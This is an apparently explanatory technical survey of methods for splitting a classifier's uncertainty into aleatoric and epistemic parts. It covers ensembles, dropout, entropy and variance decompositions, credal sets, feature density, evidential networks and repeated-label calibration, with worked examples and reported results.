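There are two common ways to get several models. One is to train an ensemble, usually of only five to ten networks because each one takes a lot of compute. The other is dropout, which needs only one network and switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. If a developer leaves dropout on after training, repeated passes over the same input give different outputs. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes with 20% of units switched off, which can make a prediction about 50 times slower.

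Let p₁ to p_N be the N outputs, each a list of class probabilities, and let p̄ be their average. The standard split is

total = H(p̄),

aleatoric = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ),

epistemic = total − aleatoric.

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, as with the drawer of coins. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's output from p̄, so it is zero only if all the models give the same output.

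These three ensembles have the same average output, 50%:

| Outputs | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half 73%, half 27% | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

In the last row, each network gives one class a fairly high probability, so the average entropy is low and most of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

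*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, because it is defined only if the model's parameters are random. The formula therefore treats the trained networks as samples from a learner's beliefs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they are, and Young's theorems show how far the networks can diverge from such samples.

### Predicting a variance for each score

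Kendall and Gal developed another aleatoric estimate that needs only one network. It is easiest to follow for numerical predictions, such as the distance to an object in a photograph. The network outputs a prediction ŷ and a variance σ², and training minimises

(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

A larger σ² reduces the first term but increases the second. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar inputs, so the network learns how noisy those inputs are without needing noise labels.

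For classification, Kendall and Gal moved the noise to the scores that go into the softmax function (the "logits"):

1. The network outputs a score and a variance for each class.
2. The program adds random, normally distributed noise with those variances to the scores, and repeats this many times.
3. Softmax converts each noisy set of scores into probabilities, and the program averages them.
4. Training minimises the log loss of these averages.

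This takes little compute because the network runs only once per input and the program repeats only the last steps. If one of two classes leads by 4 points, softmax gives it 98%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to that lead lowers the average probability to 82%.

However, a lead of 1.51 with no noise also gives 82%. The loss depends only on the average probability, so the labels at one input can't determine which combination of lead and noise is right. The predicted variance alone therefore doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, 0.68 bits here, is a better candidate, and Kendall and Gal reported an entropy as their aleatoric estimate for classification.

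The variance does change training, because the network can reduce the influence of examples that look noisy. On street scenes, this raised a standard score for overlap with the correct regions from 67.1 to 67.4. Dropout passes alone gave 67.2, and using both gave 67.5.

Kendall and Gal also compared networks that estimated only aleatoric uncertainty with networks that estimated only epistemic uncertainty. Discarding the most uncertain pixels improved precision in almost the same way for both. They suggested that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly compensates for the missing kind. This was an early sign that the two kinds might be hard to separate.

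### How ignorance distorts the aleatoric estimate

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the models' outputs, not the entropy of the true η(x). In the bell-curve example, suppose an ensemble has two networks that learned the right shape for η(x), but one puts the boundary at −0.5 and the other at +0.5 instead of 0.

| Input x | True aleatoric uncertainty | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
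|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 0.13 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.01 bits |

The aleatoric estimate is too low at the true boundary and too high further away. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, and that the size of the error can't be determined as long as the learner has any epistemic uncertainty.

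Their main example is the uniform belief from the stranger's coin example, in which every value of η from 0 to 1 is equally likely. People often use this belief to represent complete ignorance, but the split counts only 0.28 of its 1 bit of uncertainty as epistemic. The other 0.72 bits are the average entropy, ∫₀¹ H(η) dη = 1/(2 ln 2), and count as aleatoric.

Wimmer and colleagues object that an ignorant learner knows only that the true aleatoric uncertainty is between 0 and 1 bit. If a factory is known to produce coins of every bias equally often, 0.72 bits is a well-founded average for the aleatoric uncertainty of its coins. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gets the same 0.72 bits by assuming a uniform distribution over its bias, but has no evidence for that assumption.

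We could reply that 0.72 is only the learner's best guess. Bickford Smith and colleagues take roughly this view in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They treat the average entropy as an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the mutual information as an estimate of the uncertainty that data would remove. Both estimates can be highly inaccurate. On this view, the calculation is correct, but it is a mistake to report its results as measurements.

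### The axioms

Wimmer and colleagues also list axioms that any reasonable split should satisfy. In these axioms, a "belief" is a probability distribution over the possible values of η.

| Axiom | Does the entropy split satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A0: No measure is negative | Yes |
| A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero if η is known exactly | Yes |
| A2: Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief | Only total |
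| A3: Spreading a belief out around the same mean increases total and epistemic uncertainty | Only epistemic |
| A4: Shifting a belief towards equal class probabilities increases total and aleatoric uncertainty | Only total, in general |
| A5: Shifting a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No |

Mutual information violates A2 because it is highest, at 1 bit, for the learner from Kirchhof and colleagues that has ruled out every value of η except 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

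The table differs from their paper on A3, because the paper's claim that mutual information fails this axiom appears to be a mistake. The total depends only on the mean of the belief, so spreading the belief out around the same mean doesn't change it. The entropy curve bends downwards, so the spreading lowers the average entropy. Mutual information is the total minus this average, so it must rise. The paper's example compares beliefs with means of 70% and 50%, but the axiom only covers beliefs with the same mean. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, later proved that a version computed separately for each class satisfies A3. With two classes, that version is twice the ordinary one.

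A5 fails because the same spread in η gives a larger epistemic part near certainty. If η is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the epistemic part is 0.04 bits. If the range is 60% to 100%, it is 0.07 bits. Whether this is a defect depends on the application. An error of one percentage point matters little at 50%, but at 99% it could double the chance of a missed disease.

### Digits, photographs and rectangles

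Wimmer and colleagues tested the split with ensembles of ten networks. They also used a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, and drew ten networks from that distribution.

In one experiment, researchers increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. They expected the estimated aleatoric uncertainty of the test images to rise toward its true value, which doesn't depend on the training set. In three of four cases the estimate started high and fell instead, most clearly on CIFAR-10. A network trained on very few images may spread its probabilities across classes because it has learned little, and the formula counts that spread as aleatoric.

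In another experiment, they lowered the resolution of the images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimate rose, as it should. The epistemic estimate generally stayed very low even when accuracy collapsed, although they had expected some increase. This result is weaker evidence against the method, because a nine-pixel image is a much simpler input, and a learner with thousands of examples might estimate its class probabilities quite well.

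They also trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. These shapes lie between the classes, so the uncertainty should be mainly aleatoric. The ensemble's results were roughly as expected, but with the Laplace approximation most of the uncertainty came out as epistemic. For random polygons, which were unlike anything in the training set, the Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic part, while the ensemble raised both. The total uncertainty from the Laplace approximation was also about five times as high as the ensemble's. The split depends heavily on how a developer obtains the models, even when the formula is the same.

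### Variance instead of entropy

Sale and colleagues replaced entropy with variance. They treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If p is a model's probability for the class, and p̄ is the average over the models, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average is the aleatoric part, and the variance between models is the epistemic part. Summing over the classes gives a single score for the input.

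For the ensemble with outputs of 95% and 5%, the total uncertainty for each class is 0.25, of which 0.2025 (81%) is epistemic, compared with 71% under the entropy split. The variance doesn't change when a belief shifts without changing shape, so this measure satisfies A5. But it still fails A2 for epistemic uncertainty. The uniform belief has a total of 1/4 and a variance of 1/12, so two thirds of the total is aleatoric even though this belief represents complete ignorance.

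Satisfying more of the axioms made little practical difference. Sale and colleagues used the epistemic scores of five-network ensembles to detect unfamiliar images. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUC, mutual information | AUC, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.895 | 0.882 |
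| Clothing | Japanese characters | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.760 | 0.761 |

Accuracy after discarding the most uncertain predictions was also nearly the same for total entropy and total variance.

The label-wise form does give extra information. On one scan of a patient with tumours, the uncertainty was low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask an expert to label more examples of those two diseases.

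Variance can understate disagreement about rare classes, though. If the average probability of a class is 1%, its variance can be at most 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, even if one model in a hundred is certain of that class and the others rule it out. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) therefore divide each class's variance by twice its average probability, which raises the upper limit for the 1% class to about 0.5. They deliberately give up A5 by doing this. The resulting class scores add up to approximately the mutual information.

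They tested this on photographs of the retina, where missing a severe case can lead to blindness. Their classifier passed uncertain cases to a doctor, and they measured how often it misread severe cases among those it kept. Averaged over different referral rates, this risk was 34.7% lower with their score for the severe classes than with mutual information, and 56.2% lower than with variance. Much of the advantage may come from measuring uncertainty for the severe classes specifically, which a single total over all classes can't do.

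The approximation gets worse when models disagree strongly. For the ensemble whose models output 95% and 5%, it gives 0.58 bits instead of 0.71. Toure and Stephens provide a warning score based on how lopsided the outputs are, but the outputs here are symmetric, so the score is zero despite the error.

### A measure for each loss

The entropy and variance splits are special cases of one construction based on a proper scoring rule, a loss function whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The total uncertainty is the lowest loss a learner can expect given its current belief. The aleatoric part is the loss it expects to remain after learning the true η, and the epistemic part is the difference. Log loss gives entropy and mutual information, while squared error gives the variance split. Sebastian Gruber's *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification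 via Proper Scores* (2025) extends the approach to systems that generate images, audio and text.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use a related derivation as a reply to the axioms. They argue that measures of uncertainty don't need axioms of their own, because they follow from the choice of loss and model. For log loss, their result is

average of −Σₖ pₖ log₂ ηₖ = KL(p̄ ‖ η) + epistemic + aleatoric,

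where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average on the left runs over the models. The left side is large when models put probability on classes that are very unlikely in reality.

The divergence term, called bias, measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The standard split leaves it out because calculating it requires the true η. Suppose every network outputs 90% at an input where η is 50%. The bias is 0.53 bits, but the split gives 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, because the networks all make the same mistake and so don't disagree.

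Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) argues that a confident learner should get a low epistemic score even if its predictions are badly miscalibrated, because the score is meant to describe the learner's belief. This definition is consistent, but a hospital that wants to know when to distrust a classifier needs more than this score.

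Alamri and colleagues also show that whether uncertainty is labeled "epistemic" depends on what a developer deploys. If a hospital plans to use one network from the 95% and 5% ensemble, the 0.71 bits of disagreement measure its uncertainty about which network it will get. If the hospital deploys the average of all the networks, that uncertainty disappears. The average outputs 50%, and the 0.71 bits become part of that prediction's 1 bit of entropy. Only the label changes, since the networks contradict each other in both cases, and the hospital still has reason to collect more data.

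Log loss still allows several measures of disagreement. For this ensemble, the average divergence of the outputs from their mean, called mutual information, is 0.71 bits. Reversing the direction of the divergence gives 1.20 bits, and averaging it over all pairs of networks gives 1.91 bits. If the outputs were 0% and 100%, mutual information would be 1 bit and the other two measures would be infinite. A fixed threshold such as "refer cases above 0.5 bits" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the measure.

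### Sets of probabilities

Another response to Wimmer and colleagues' objections is to represent ignorance with a credal set instead of a probability distribution. A credal set is a set of possible class probabilities with no weights attached. With two classes, it is a range of values for η, and the generalised Hartley measure, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty for these sets, is the width of that range.

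| What the learner knows about η | Mutual information | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 1 |
| It is either 0% or 100% | 1 | 1 |

The width gives complete ignorance the highest possible score, as A2 requires, and it doesn't change when the range shifts. But it can't distinguish the last two rows, because these sets usually include every value between their end points.

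The highest entropy in the set can serve as total uncertainty. Under complete ignorance, total and epistemic uncertainty are then both 1 bit, which leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if both measures start at the same maximum and the parts must add up to the total. The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and this bound rises towards the true value as the learner gets more data.

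Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, built credal sets from ensembles. They let each model's weight vary from half to twice an equal share, then calculated the range of possible averages. If the networks in the 95% and 5% ensemble fit the training data equally well, the average can range from 27.5% to 72.5%, so the epistemic part is 0.45 bits. With no limit on the weights, the range would be 5% to 95% and the epistemic part 0.9 bits. The factor of two was an untuned default, so the absolute values are somewhat arbitrary.

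They compared the methods on standard tabular datasets, using ensembles of ten decision trees and discarding the most uncertain predictions. The scores for total uncertainty performed almost identically. The generalised Hartley measure seemed to be the best epistemic score and the lowest entropy in the set seemed to be the best aleatoric score, but these two don't add up to the highest entropy. The scores obtained by subtraction, which make the parts add up, performed poorly. This supports Wimmer and colleagues' doubts about requiring the two parts to add up to the total.

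### Combinations that N models cannot produce

The number of models also limits the entropy split. Suppose five networks classify an input into two classes, and each assigns probability 1 to one class. The aleatoric part is then zero, and the epistemic part can take only three values, depending on the vote: 0 bits for 5–0, 0.72 for 4–1, and 0.97 for 3–2.

In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values an unlimited number of models could produce but N models can't. At the boundary of this region, at most one model is unsure. If two were unsure, we could lower the smaller of their two probabilities and raise the other by the same amount, which would reduce the average entropy without changing the average output. One unsure model has an entropy of at most 1 bit,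 so the aleatoric part at the boundary is at most 1/N bits, or log(2)/N in the paper's natural logarithms. The proof covers two classes. For more classes the boundary is a conjecture, which simulations and trained networks support.

The limit matters most for confident predictions. If five networks have an average output of 98%, none of them can confidently predict the other class, since a single output of 0% would bring the average to 80% or lower. The largest possible disagreement is four outputs of 100% and one of 90%. This gives 0.094 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.048 bits of epistemic uncertainty, so the epistemic share can't exceed 34%.

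| Number of models | Highest epistemic share, average output 98% | Highest epistemic share, average output 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 20% |
| 10 | 49% | 29% |
| 20 | 66% | 38% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% |

With five models and two classes, the aleatoric part is always larger than the epistemic part if the models' average probability for the predicted class is above about 93%. Accurate classifiers are this confident on most inputs. A developer learns nothing about the data by finding that aleatoric uncertainty is larger on those inputs, because the formula always gives that result.

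Small ensembles also underestimate the epistemic part on average. Suppose that half of all possible networks output 0% and half output 100%, so that the true mutual information is 1 bit. Two randomly chosen networks agree half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. With five networks it is 0.83 bits. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each network left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. With two networks, this doubles the estimate, which corrects the average but gives each pair that disagrees a score of 2 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two classes. The corrected values are therefore more useful for comparing averages than for judging a single input.

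Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They used both ensembles and dropout, and left three of the ten classes out of training to serve as unfamiliar inputs. The results stayed within the predicted limits. Adding models increased the epistemic share and made both scores better at detecting the unfamiliar classes.

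Larger networks also had better accuracy and detection, but the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. The aleatoric score was often better than the epistemic score at detecting the classes left out of training, even though the epistemic score is the one meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Larger networks make more confident predictions, which lowers the limit on how much they can disagree. This explains part of the decline. But the geometry doesn't require their disagreement to fall below that limit, and Christensen and colleagues accept that the decline has other causes.

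## Splitting uncertainty by density, learned evidence and repeated labels

An ensemble can detect an unfamiliar input only if its networks disagree about it, and running several networks multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. A more direct approach checks whether the training set contains similar inputs. In the bell-curve example, inputs are about 3,600 times as dense at x = 0 as at x = 5. A patient at 0 is familiar but ambiguous, since η is 50%, while a patient at 5 is unfamiliar, even though the formula for η gives a 99.995% chance of being positive.

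### The density of internal features

Nobody can estimate a density reliably from thousands of raw pixel values. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore estimate it from a network's features, the numbers that its last convolutional layer computes from an image. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, needs only one network:

1. Train a classifier.
2. Run the training images through it once and record their features.
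3. Fit a normal distribution to the features of each class.
4. For a new image with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ πₖqₖ(z), where πₖ is the share of class k in the training data and qₖ is its fitted normal distribution.

If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and the developer should distrust the predicted probabilities. If the density is high, the entropy of the network's ordinary output is used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

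The output's entropy can't measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has the same total uncertainty at two inputs but its networks disagree more at the first. Their average entropy must then be lower at the first input, so at least one network has lower entropy there. That network's entropy alone would rank the first input as less uncertain, even though its epistemic uncertainty is higher. The fitted normal distributions can't measure both kinds well either. When Mukhoti and colleagues used them to predict classes on CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 4.1%, compared with 2.3% for the ordinary output.

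They tested the method on the mix of ordinary and ambiguous digits from the first section, using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs to detect.

| Network | AUC, output entropy | AUC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, because it is high for both ambiguous digits and some clothing. Density separated the ambiguous digits from the clothing almost perfectly in one network but did worse than entropy in another.

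### When different inputs share the same features

The poor results come from feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. A classifier only has to represent the differences between its own classes. If it distinguishes 1s from 7s by the top stroke alone, it may give a pair of trousers the same features as a 1, and no density computed from those features can separate the two inputs.

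To prevent this, Mukhoti and colleagues want distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(z₁, z₂) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂).

The lower limit stops the network from merging different inputs, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help maintain it. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Spectral normalisation enforces it by restricting how far each layer can stretch distances. The three networks in the table differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate either cause. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation made little difference to a network that already had residual connections, which suggests that the connections matter more.

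Density also has no natural unit, because its value depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature value would lower the density without making any image less familiar. When Mukhoti and colleagues increased the training set from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of test images rose from −1,715 to −325, while an ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.457 to 0.048. Both changes are consistent with more data reducing epistemic uncertainty. But while a developer can use density to rank inputs for one network, they can't add it to an entropy in bits or use it to calculate what share of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

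Low density also doesn't always mean that the learner's estimate of η is uncertain. In the bell-curve example, the logarithm of the odds is exactly 2x. A learner that correctly assumes the relationship is linear can estimate its slope from patients near 0 and extrapolate accurately to x = 5. Heiss and colleagues make the same point about linear relationships in general, that how uncertain a model should be far from its data depends on its assumptions.

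### A network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution

Evidential methods train one network to output a whole distribution over the possible class probabilities. Prior networks and evidential deep learning, both from 2018, use the Dirichlet distribution. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its density is proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × …

The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class. The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α values. A larger α₀ concentrates the distribution around that average.

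The α values behave like counts. The stranger's coin starts at (1, 1), which makes every bias equally likely, and eight heads in ten tosses move it to (9, 3), with an average of 75%. With three classes, the entropy split gives:

| α values | Average probabilities | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.20 bits | 0.38 bits |
| 10, 10, 10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.54 bits | 0.05 bits |
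| 28, 1, 1 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.38 bits | 0.04 bits |

The first two rows predict the same class probabilities, but the second represents much more evidence. If a network could learn the right counts, a single run would replace an ensemble.

### Why minimising a loss gives the wrong counts

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the losses previously proposed for these networks do not reward them for representing epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and 70% of the training labels at some input are positive.

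One option is the log loss of the average prediction, which is 0.88 bits for α values of (7, 3) and also for (70, 30), because both average 70%. This loss doesn't depend on α₀, so training can't determine α₀.

Another option is to average the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution of class probabilities. This gives 0.96 bits for (7, 3) and 0.89 for (70, 30), and it keeps falling towards 0.88 as α₀ grows. Training therefore pushes the network towards complete certainty about η, however many labels it has seen. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes evidential deep learning as aiming to minimise epistemic uncertainty along with error.

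Developers usually add a penalty that pulls the output back towards the flat distribution. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution, the lowest total is at

αₖ = 1 + sₖ/λ,

where sₖ is the share of labels in class k. With λ = 0.1, the best output is (8, 4). That is correct for a Bayesian who started from the flat distribution and has seen ten labels. After 10,000 labels the correct values are (7001, 3001), but the penalised loss still gives (8, 4). The epistemic estimate reflects the developer's choice of λ instead of the amount of data.

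A different loss would not fix this as long as each input has one label. A single toss has a 50% chance of landing heads whether the coin is fair or drawn at random from a pair in which one is double-headed and the other double-tailed. Any loss computed from that toss has the same expected value in both cases, so the same report minimises it in both. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss seems to reward truthful reports of epistemic uncertainty the way log loss rewards truthful probabilities. The paper suggests that a learner would need to observe the class probabilities or start from a prior belief.

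A defender can accept the second option and treat the penalty as a prior. The penalty's weight must then fall as the number of relevant examples rises, and for images someone must decide which examples are relevant. Posterior networks (PostNet) compute the counts from feature density, which brings back the problem of feature collapse.

Another possible defence is that a score can rank inputs usefully even if its values are wrong. *probly* tested this in November 2026, using "near" images from classes similar to the training classes and "far" images from very different sources. The table gives the AUC for detecting each kind.

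| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Feature density | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| PostNet | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Both evidential methods did worse than an ordinary network in every column, so the practical defence fails here too. A successor to PostNet scored 0.22 on the far images for CIFAR-10. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.78, so a fault in the implementation or its settings may partly explain the low score.

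Density from a single network matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, it was much worse than an ordinary network at detecting images of new classes that resemble the known ones. These images are the hardest for density because a new breed of dog, for example, probably has features close to those of the breeds in the training set.

### Two labels for the same input

Repeated labels supply some of the missing information about η. In the calibration example, every scan at the first hospital is ambiguous (η is 0.5), and every scan at the second is clear (η is 0 for half the scans and 1 for the other half). With one label per scan, half the labels are positive at both hospitals, so a predictor that can't distinguish between scans can't determine which hospital they came from.

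Now suppose two doctors label each scan independently, each giving a positive label with probability η. At the first hospital, both labels are positive for 25% of scans. At the second, the doctors always agree, so both are positive for 50%. In general,

share of inputs with two positive labels = average of η² = (average of η)² + variance of η.

The variance of η is 0 at the first hospital and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 at the second. If η were 0.3 for half the scans and 0.7 for the rest, both labels would be positive for 29% of scans, giving a variance of 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04. This variance is the epistemic part of the split described in the previous section, but here it comes from data instead of from disagreement between networks.

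The labels must be independent given the scan. If the second doctor copies the first doctor's label half the time, both labels are positive for 37.5% of scans at the first hospital. The formula then gives a variance of 0.125 when the true variance is zero, and a developer would try to train a better model on scans that contain no more information. Some labels can't be repeated at all, such as whether a patient survived an operation.

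### Predicting pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained networks to predict two labels at once. For ten classes, the output is a 10 × 10 table of probabilities, one for each pair. The developer then compares the network's probability for class y with its probability for y after it has been told that the first label was y. If the network already knows η, the first label adds nothing. Johnson and colleagues call using it "cheating", and measure the epistemic variance as

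V = p(y) × (p(y given that the first label was y) − p(y)).

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 at the hospital with ambiguous scans and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 at the hospital with clear scans.

They prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between p(y) and the true probability over the inputs that the network treats alike. This gives a confidence interval, because for any β, at most a fraction β of those inputs can have a gap of √(V/β) or more. With β = 0.05 and V = 0.0005, at least 95% of the inputs have a true probability within 10 percentage points of the prediction. If V is 0.01, the margin grows to about 45 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

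Real networks are rarely perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also give a two-class correction that assumes nothing about η. With labels y₁ and y₂ coded as 0 or 1 and a prediction p, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages to exactly (η − p)². A developer can therefore check the estimated variances against held-out pairs and scale them up if they are too small. With only one label per input, the nearest equivalent is (y − p)², whose average also includes the label's own randomness, η(1 − η).

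The test of pair prediction used CIFAR-10H, with the annotators' vote shares as the true probabilities. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error, summed over the classes. SNGP is a type of network that produces its own variance estimate, so the last two rows show the effect of training it on pairs.

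| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate didn't change when its actual error almost tripled. Training on pairs made the SNGP estimate about right in both versions, and accuracy on the original labels stayed at 94.9%. All the methods trained on the same labels, so the pairs network's only extra information was which labels belonged together. An ordinary network trained on pairs did less well, estimating an error of 0.052 when the actual error was 0.068. The networks also sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible for calibrated predictions, so the researchers added a penalty against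 them.

The same comparison works when there are too many possible answers to list. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π. They divided the probability the model gave a statement by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it as a first answer. For a calibrated model, one minus this ratio, averaged over the answers the model gives, is an upper limit on the share of false statements. The limit usually held, but some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of 10,000 or more.

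### Higher-order calibration

Two labels per input are enough to recover the mean and variance of η within a group of inputs. With k labels per input, a developer can recover the averages of η, η², …, η^k, which describe the distribution of η in more detail. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) calls a predictor higher-order calibrated if the distribution it outputs matches the distribution of η among all inputs that get the same output. The predictor's aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in that group, whatever the data looks like.

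Their simplest method starts from an ordinary trained network. The developer groups inputs with similar predictions, collects k labels for a sample of inputs in each group, and records each input's vote shares. The group's list of vote shares becomes the new prediction for every input in that group. At the hospital with clear scans and two labels per scan, the list would contain only 0% and 100%.

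Two labels per input are too few if the developer averages the entropies of the vote shares. At the hospital with ambiguous scans, the two doctors agree on half the scans, and the vote shares for those scans have zero entropy. The average is 0.5 bits instead of 1, so half of the aleatoric uncertainty appears as epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues avoid this for the Brier entropy, 4η(1 − η), because its average depends only on the averages of η and η², which two labels per input are enough to estimate. A more accurate estimate of Shannon entropy, the kind measured in bits, needs more labels per input.

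Their guarantee for the Brier entropy requires about 74,000 labelled pairs from a group to estimate that group's average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number is this large because the proof first estimates the whole distribution of pairs. The average Brier entropy is just twice the share of pairs whose labels disagree, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on estimating a share, reduces the requirement to about 740 pairs. With 100 groups, that is still about 74,000 pairs, or 148,000 labels.

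Recovering the whole distribution becomes much harder with more classes. With ten classes, there are 55 possible sets of two votes but 92,378 possible sets of ten votes, and the number of inputs the theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible sets. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to divide a fixed budget between labelling more inputs and labelling the same inputs more often.

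In their experiment on CIFAR-10H, they used half the images for calibration and half for testing, with 100 groups defined by the predicted class and its probability. The error in the aleatoric estimate fell as they used more votes per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the highest epistemic share mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, which people recognised easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures, though one was a seemingly clear photograph of a cat that annotators had disagreed about.

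The guarantee applies to groups, so it doesn't identify which scans within a group are ambiguous. A predictor that puts every patient into one group can be higher-order calibrated, and at the hospital with clear scans it would correctly classify all its uncertainty as epistemic. The hospital would know that a better model was possible, but more labels of the same kind would help only if that model could learn to separate the scans. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the population that supplied the repeated labels, so it doesn't cover the shirt shown to a digit classifier.

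### Rescaling an ensemble with two constants

Most datasets have one label per input, and developers who already have an ensemble may want to improve it without collecting more. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, adjusts the aleatoric and epistemic parts of an ensemble's predictions separately. Let f₁ to f_M be the scores that M networks compute before softmax, and f̄ their average. JUCAL predicts

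average over the networks of softmax(((1 − c₂)f̄ + c₂fₘ)/c₁).

Raising c₁ makes each network's output flatter, while raising c₂ moves the networks' scores further from their average. The algorithm tries many pairs of values on held-out data and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss.

Suppose two networks give log-odds of 3 and −1 for the positive class. Their average prediction is 61%. Setting c₂ to 2 moves the log-odds to 5 and −3, and the average falls to 52%. At an input where both networks give log-odds of 1, the prediction stays at 73%. JUCAL can therefore make an ensemble less confident where its networks disagree without changing its confidence where they agree, which ordinary temperature scaling can't do.

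Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of older language models, with 17 million to 770 million parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned for six text classification tasks. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15%. It also shortened the list of classes needed to include the right one with high confidence, usually 99%, by up to 20%. On most datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling and took about a tenth of the computation to run. Fine-tuning the models had taken 3,800 GPU hours, while JUCAL needed a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

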